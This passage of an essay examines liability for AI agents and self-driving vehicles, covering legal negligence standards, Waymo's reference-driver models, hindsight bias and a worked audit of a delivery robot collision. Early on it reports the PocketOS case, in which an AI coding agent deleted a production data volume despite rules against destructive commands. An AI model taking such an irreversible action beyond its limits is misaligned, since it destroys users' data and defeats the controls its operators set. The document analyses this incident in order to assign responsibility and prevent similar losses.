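*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives a coding agent more specific instructions. The agent must get confirmation before it deletes files, drops database tables, overwrites shared code or sends messages. If it finds unfamiliar files, it should investigate before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. A user can waive the confirmations by asking for more autonomy, but the agent must still attend to the risks.

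Such instructions do not guarantee careful behaviour. The PocketOS agent was working under rules against destructive commands, and Anthropic had published its constitution three months earlier. Crane concluded that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. He is right about deletions, where a delay or a token with narrower permissions works whatever the model does. Forwarding the wrong one of two emails is harder to prevent this way, because the agent needs permission to forward email.

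A developer that tells its agent to investigate before deleting could also find it hard to argue in court that a careless deletion was unforeseeable.

### Whose care a court would judge

After a loss like PocketOS's, a court would have to decide which person or company is responsible for what the agent did, and what standard to apply. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards, such as negligence law's reasonable person, because many legal rules depend on intent and AI programs have none. The people and companies that design and use the software would be responsible for it, and using a program in place of a human should not reduce the care they owe.

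On this approach, a court could ask whether a reasonable programmer would have deleted the PocketOS volume without first checking what it held. The answer is surely no, and the court would not need to know why the agent deleted it. Deciding who should pay is harder, because at least four companies could have prevented the loss.

| Company | What it could have done | What it could argue |
|---|---|---|
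| PocketOS, the user | Kept recent backups elsewhere and the token out of the agent's reach | Nobody warned it what the token could do |
| Cursor, which made the coding tool | Blocked deletions that nobody had approved | The agent sent an ordinary web request, which is hard to recognise as a deletion |
| Anthropic, which made the model | Trained the model to check more reliably | It does not control which tools and tokens customers connect |
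| Railway, the host | Delayed the deletion and steered users to narrower tokens | The request carried a valid token |

PocketOS would be both a claimant and partly to blame. The rental firms had no control over any of this, but courts in Britain and the United States are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses like theirs. The companies' contracts may limit their liability further. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

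One objection to judging the agent's conduct is that a developer would have to pay even if it had designed and tested the agent carefully, which is closer to strict liability, where fault does not matter. Ayres and Balkin's comparison with human workers suggests a reply, since an employer already pays for an employee's negligence at work, however carefully it chose and trained them. The reply is stronger when applied to a business that replaces its staff with an agent than to a developer whose model thousands of other businesses use in ways the developer cannot supervise.

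The reasonable person may also be a poor benchmark. An agent can read a whole manual in seconds, so it should not be excused for skipping one, as a court might excuse a busy programmer. But it may lack knowledge that any colleague would have, such as which server the business depends on. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), accepted the human benchmark as a starting point but argued that computers should set the standard once they are safer than people. The experiments above suggest that agents are not yet ready to set the standard for deletions.

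Courts could instead judge only the user's care. Andrew Selbst, in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), warned that users often cannot foresee or detect an AI system's particular errors, so this approach could leave injured people without a remedy. His point applies to the exact command that destroyed PocketOS's data, but less to the general danger of leaving a powerful token where an agent can find it, especially after the publicity about Replit.

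In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a case in which the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, although the policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

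The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Formally, the tribunal judged the company's care rather than the chatbot's. But it had little evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and it inferred the lack of care largely from the wrong answer, which in practice is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose.

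## How to audit the choice of caution after harm

A collision is weaker evidence of carelessness than the chatbot's wrong answer was in *Moffatt*, because even a car driven with care will occasionally hit someone who steps out from behind a van, and most reckless driving causes no collision. To judge the car fairly, an investigator has to work out what speed was reasonable before anyone came into view. This requires a standard of care, a record of the car's approach and some safeguard against hindsight bias.

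### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already uses the "careful and competent" benchmark for human drivers.

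The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. Under the third, vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", including potential hazards. A car that passes a row of vans outside a school at full speed would seem to breach this principle, but the draft gives no speed, distance or probability. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to produce reliable figures, and the figures would arrive after officials had authorised the vehicle.

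The department prefers to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours that examiners can test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The British statement is still a draft. According to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026 and the final text will go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. The statement is mainly meant to guide authorisation, but the department says it could also help officials judge a collision afterwards and decide on sanctions.

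People injured by a self-driving car in Britain often won't need to prove carelessness, because a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when such a car causes an accident while driving itself. The standard of care will matter more to regulators, and to insurers trying to recover the money from a manufacturer.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, uses nearly the same words, "competent and careful". It covers lane-keeping systems on motorway-like roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use. Its guidance quantifies the careful driver's reaction when another vehicle cuts in: 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds before braking starts, and braking of up to about 7.6 m/s². The regulation also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian crossing in front of it, but only an unobstructed one. Neither the figures nor this requirement specifies how fast a car should approach a parked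 van that could hide a pedestrian.

The newer UN regulation for driverless systems, which could take effect in early 2027, adopts the careful and competent driver as a "general concept". Officials in several countries will therefore soon apply the same phrase to city streets, where nobody has yet defined it numerically.

### Ordinary negligence for a computer driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose that courts treat the driving software as a "computer driver", a legal fiction. A judge or jury could find the computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than they would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be responsible for that negligence.

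A claimant could then argue about how the car drove, as the boy's lawyers did in *Toropdar*, without having to show which part of the software was defective. Widen and Koopman (2023) add in *Winning the Imitation Game* that the new category would keep liability decisions with the American states. Those decisions might otherwise shift to the federal government, which regulates vehicle equipment. The proposal includes draft statutory text but binds no court unless a legislature enacts it.

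In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also reject the defence that a fleet is safer than people on average. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. In another example, total deaths halve but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept either result. They argue that a lower total is necessary but does not excuse negligent driving in a particular case.

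The weak point in their wording is "attentive and unimpaired", because a sober driver with both eyes on the road can still pass a line of vans at 30 mph. The wording therefore relies on the phrase "in similar circumstances", which lets a jury decide that the vans and the nearby school called for less speed. Waymo's first reference driver has the same gap, and no jury decides whether its speed suited the circumstances.

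### A reference driver that wakes up when the conflict starts

Waymo's 2022 NIEON model estimates when a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict would respond to another road user's surprising move, and whether the response would prevent a collision. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often offers no clear moment from which to measure response time. The model measures it from the first surprising evidence of a conflict.

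Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company uses the model. Response time follows a straight line:

response time = fixed minimum + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to become unmistakable. The reference driver responds slowly to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane, because the ramp-up is long, and faster to a pedestrian who jumps from the back of a truck. Waymo sets a lower minimum response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the reference driver harder to beat. The model then simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, though a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

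This is a demanding standard for reactions. Kusano and colleagues say that no human drives with such constant attention. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk. Before launching in a new area, Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as the model in each group of simulated conflicts, on both collisions and likely serious injuries.

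But the comparison says nothing about approach speed if both drivers start at the same one. Suppose a child steps out 9 metres ahead of the car. The table gives the impact speeds for a car that reacts in a fifth of a second and for a reference driver who needs a full second, both with firm braking. (The one-second figure is a simplification of Waymo's model.)

| Speed both drivers start from | Automated car | Reference driver |
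|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | stops | hits at 9 mph |
| 20 mph | stops | hits at 20 mph |
| 30 mph | hits at 22 mph | hits at 30 mph |

The automated car does at least as well in every row, and would do so at any other speed, because it reacts sooner and brakes as hard. A car that raced past the van would pass this test, even though a human who had slowed to 13 mph would not have hit the child.

The choice of test scenarios makes the problem worse. Kusano and colleagues see little use in adding many scenarios that the reference driver cannot avoid, because both drivers would have the same outcome. Those scenarios include the Anticipatory kind from the *OnCue* tests, where only earlier caution would have helped. Waymo also uses other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulation of ordinary driving, which might catch a car that approaches too fast.

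### The 2026 model and how it decides

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor called ReD, short for reference driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. It holds that people and animals act so as to observe what they expect and prefer, and so keep surprise low. The modelled driver expects to keep moving, stay in lane and not crash. Every fifth of a second, the simulation goes through these steps:

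1. The driver sees how large the other vehicle looks and how fast it is growing, and estimates its distance and speed from that. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
2. The driver imagines 75 possible versions of what the other vehicle may do next. Most of them obey the traffic rules until the other vehicle visibly breaks one.
3. The driver compares the current plan with the best outcome imaginable. The shortfall is the surprise, and it adds up over time.
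4. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver draws up a new plan for the next six seconds. Otherwise the old plan continues.
5. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

The new plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when the driver expects it to lead to what they prefer to observe, such as a clear lane at the desired speed. It has high epistemic value when it would reveal something the driver is unsure about. For example, edging out to see round a van has epistemic value.

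In one run, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while both are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 more to operate the pedals. The model produces the total of 1.4 seconds rather than taking it as an input.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict and then tried it, unchanged, on a third.

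| Conflict | Simulated runs | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 896 | Earlier studies of braking | Responses slow down as the gap grows, as people's do |
| Oncoming vehicle crosses into the lane, at three angles | 192 | 21 or 22 drivers per angle | Collided in 82 per cent of runs at the middle angle, where most people also crashed |
| Vehicle turns right into the driver's path (not used for tuning) | 192 | 26 drivers in each of two versions | Median reaction times mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's |

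This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person in a sudden conflict between two vehicles, but weaker evidence that it is a careful and competent driver, which is how Waymo describes it. The model is realistic partly because it crashes when people crash. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, collisions at the middle angle fell from 82 to 52 per cent. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every collision with the turning vehicle that never stopped. A machine need not share these human limits, so a court might reasonably expect more of it.

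None of the three conflicts involves a pedestrian or a blocked view. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs to represent how people perceive someone moving sideways into the street, and to treat several road users behind an obstruction more fully.

### Whose speed does the model use?

In the paper's list of settings, the driver's preferred speed equals the speed at which the simulation begins. If an investigator starts the model at the speed of the car under investigation, the modelled driver will try to keep that speed until something goes wrong. The model also prefers a safe margin, so it can slow down when it is following another vehicle too closely, but in the published tests its approach speed is set by its starting speed.

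Waymo says that ReD can also model "proactive avoidance", or how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. An earlier model from the same line of research, described in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), does something similar. It simulated a driver approaching a parked bus at the speed limit of 10 m/s (22 mph). When the driver thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a pedestrian behind the bus, the car slowed, then sped up again once the driver could see that nobody was there. When it had room to move, the car also shifted left within its lane, which let the driver rule out a pedestrian about a second sooner.

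Engström and colleagues then set the driver's estimate to zero and changed nothing else. The car drove past at about 10 m/s. They describe this as the best behaviour for a driver with a wrong belief, and compare it to how a novice or drunk driver behaves.

The theory can produce an approach speed only after someone supplies the probability that a person is hidden. Twenty per cent is convenient for a demonstration but far too high for an ordinary parked bus, especially as the simulated pedestrian, if present, always steps out. British judges disagree about this probability under the name of "real risk", but in the model it is an assumption. An investigator who reports that the reference driver would have slowed to 12 mph has to state the probability used to calculate that speed.

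Koopman's objection to Waymo's Santa Monica comparison therefore applies to both reference drivers. An auditor needs to know how hard a careful driver would have hit the child from a given speed, and can use the reference drivers to estimate that. To judge the speed itself, it would be better to measure how fast people pass similar obstructions. Under the tenth of Britain's draft principles, any such comparison should use comparable places and drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That group would still include attentive drivers who habitually pass vans too fast.

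A claimant's paid expert might also need separate permission to use the research code. Waymo has released it under a non-commercial licence, which covers research and publication.

### Judging a precaution after the flood

Knowing the outcome changes what people think was reasonable beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a case about a city and a riverside property that might flood. One group decided, as if at a planning hearing, whether the city should pay for a precaution. Another group was told that the flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent to go without it. The two groups saw parallel evidence.

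In the first group, 24 per cent thought the precaution necessary, while in the second, 57 per cent found the city negligent for leaving it out. The second group also rated the flood as having been more likely. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a procedure meant to counteract hindsight bias, but it made no significant difference. This is discouraging for judges, who usually guard against the bias by reminding themselves of it.

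Other studies have found the same effect, though with different cases and participants from the flood study. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) found it among professional judges in Germany. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. A harmful outcome raised people's estimates of how probable the harm had been, and those higher estimates led to harsher judgments of negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń also tested three ways of reducing the bias, with mixed but partly promising results.

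An auditor can legitimately learn some things from an accident. If a robot hits somebody on its fiftieth trip past a gateway, an estimate of one collision in a million trips was probably wrong. But a careful designer could not have used that evidence before the accident.

With a robot's logs, an auditor can prevent knowledge of the injury from influencing assessors, a safeguard courts rarely have. The auditor can cut each recording just before anyone appears, mix the approach that ended in injury with nine that ended harmlessly, and ask assessors to set a reasonable speed for all ten without telling them which is which. This works for most collisions, but not for a famous one where the assessors would recognise the street.

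### What recorders keep

An ordinary car's crash recorder, if it has one, is meant for explaining crashes. The American rule requires it to record speed, accelerator and brake readings twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash. An amendment NHTSA adopted in December 2024 lengthens this to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second, for future vehicles. Regulation 157 requires a different recorder, which logs events such as the system switching on or starting an emergency manoeuvre. California goes further and requires autonomous vehicles to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

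| What an audit needs | American crash recorder | Regulation 157 recorder | California's sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | Yes, for the last few seconds | No | Usually recoverable |
| Whether the software was driving | No | Yes | Not its purpose |
| Software version | No | Yes | No |
| Which areas were out of view | No | No | Recoverable from the sensor data |
| What the software assumed was hidden there | No | No | No |
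| Slower speeds the software considered | No | No | No |

At 30 mph, a car travels 67 metres in five seconds. That is enough to see whether it slowed for one van, but it may have passed the school sign or the group of children earlier. In thirty seconds, it travels about 400 metres.

The last two rows matter most for judging caution, but all three rules leave them out. An investigator with the sensor data and the exact software can rerun the approach and recover some of what is missing, but usually needs the company's cooperation. After the Cruise dragging, officials learned how much can depend on a company's willingness to share. The British Act gives the government power to demand data, though the Department for Transport says it is still working out how to use its powers. The new UN regulation will add a system for gathering incident data.

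Rules for cars do not cover a delivery robot on a pavement, so its operator may decide what to keep.

### Five steps

An audit could proceed like this:

1. Fix what was knowable. Choose a cut-off just before the person came into view and set aside everything after it. Keep the map, the time of day, the sensor data and whatever the company could have learned from earlier trips, including things its software ignored.
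2. Recover the occlusion map, which shows the areas the sensors could not see at each moment, and the hidden road users the software allowed for. A trained network may hold no list of these. The auditor can then delete the obstruction from the recording and rerun it. If the speed does not change, the software was probably making no allowance for what the obstruction hid.
3. Rerun the approach at other speeds. Start far enough back for the choice of speed to matter, and vary the moment at which the person appears.
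4. Price the precaution. Compare the time lost at each speed with the injuries avoided, and show how the answer changes with the assumptions.
5. Judge the policy across all similar trips, then judge this trip. The answers can differ.

Logged positions and speeds remove much of the uncertainty that makes judges wary of reconstructions. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the fourth step, where it is at least visible.

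### A collision at a garden gate

In this invented example, a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 2 m/s (about 4.5 mph) towards a garden gateway hidden by a tall hedge. A woman steps out without looking when the robot is 1.2 metres from her path. The robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so it is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when it hits her. She falls and breaks her wrist.

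The auditor sets the cut-off just before she became visible. At that point the robot's map showed the gateway and its sensors had recorded the hedge. The robot had passed this gateway 40 times and detected nobody, but 40 passes are too few to mean much. The operator's fleet had recorded 2,800 hours at similar gateways, and its logs show 280 people stepping out without looking, or one every ten hours. Nobody at the company had counted them, but a careful operator could have.

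Next the auditor rebuilds the occlusion map and finds that the ground behind the hedge stayed out of view until the robot was 1.2 metres away. The settings show that the planner allowed for hidden cars at driveways but not for hidden pedestrians at gateways, so it treated the space behind the hedge as empty and kept the robot at top speed.

For the reruns, the auditor assumes that an impact above 1 m/s breaks a bone one time in 50, at a cost of $100,000, and that slower impacts do no lasting harm. A robot travelling at 2 m/s hits a person at more than 1 m/s if the person steps out when the robot is less than 1.35 metres away, a distance it covers in about 0.68 seconds. If one unwary person steps out every ten hours, the chance of such an impact is about 1 in 53,000 per pass, and the expected cost of injury is 3.8 cents per pass.

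Slowing down for the last 4 metres takes longer, and the auditor values each second of delay at 0.75 cents for the robot and the waiting customer together.

| Speed past the gateway | Stopping distance | Result in this collision | Cost of delay | Expected injury cost | Total per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.6 m | hits her at 1.3 m/s | none | 3.8 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m | stops | 0.5 cents | 2.8 cents | 3.3 cents |
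| 1 m/s | 0.55 m | stops | 1.5 cents | none | 1.5 cents |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m | stops | 4.5 cents | none | 4.5 cents |

Of these speeds, 1 m/s has the lowest total cost. Under the Hand formula, the operator was careless to let the robot pass at 2 m/s, because slowing to 1 m/s would have cost 1.5 cents and saved 3.8 cents. A claimant could not fairly demand 0.5 m/s, which triples the delay and, on these assumptions, prevents no further harm. If frail people can break a bone at lower impact speeds, the case for going slower is stronger.

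The verdict depends heavily on how often people step out. If they did so less than once every 25 hours, the downsides of slowing to 1 m/s would outweigh the benefits.

In this trip, a robot doing 1 m/s would have stopped 0.65 metres short of her, so the excessive speed also caused the injury. This calculation assumes she steps out when the robot is the same distance away as in the actual trip. If the auditor instead assumes she steps out at the same time, the slower robot is still 2.6 metres away, because it has covered less of the last 4 metres. A good report would give both figures, but the first is the more cautious basis for blame because it does not depend on the slower robot arriving later.

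Whether the policy was careless and whether more caution would have prevented the injury are separate questions. If the woman had walked into the side of the robot and fallen, slowing down might have made no difference. The policy would still be careless, and a regulator could order the operator to change it, but she would probably lose a negligence claim. If instead the logs recorded one unwary person every 100 hours, the policy of moving at 2 m/s would be reasonable. Her injury would then count as residual risk, even though a slower robot would not have injured her.

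The operator could reply by changing what counts as a similar trip. If it included every doorway and gateway in the city, most of them in plain view, it might well find only one unwary person every 100 hours in its logs. The woman's lawyers could narrow the group to hedged gateways on streets with many older residents and get a much higher rate. Both figures could be accurate. The auditor should therefore choose the group before seeing the rates, using features that the robot could have detected and acted on. A hedge beside a mapped gateway qualifies, but the ages of the people living behind it probably do not, unless the operator had that information and a proper way to use it.
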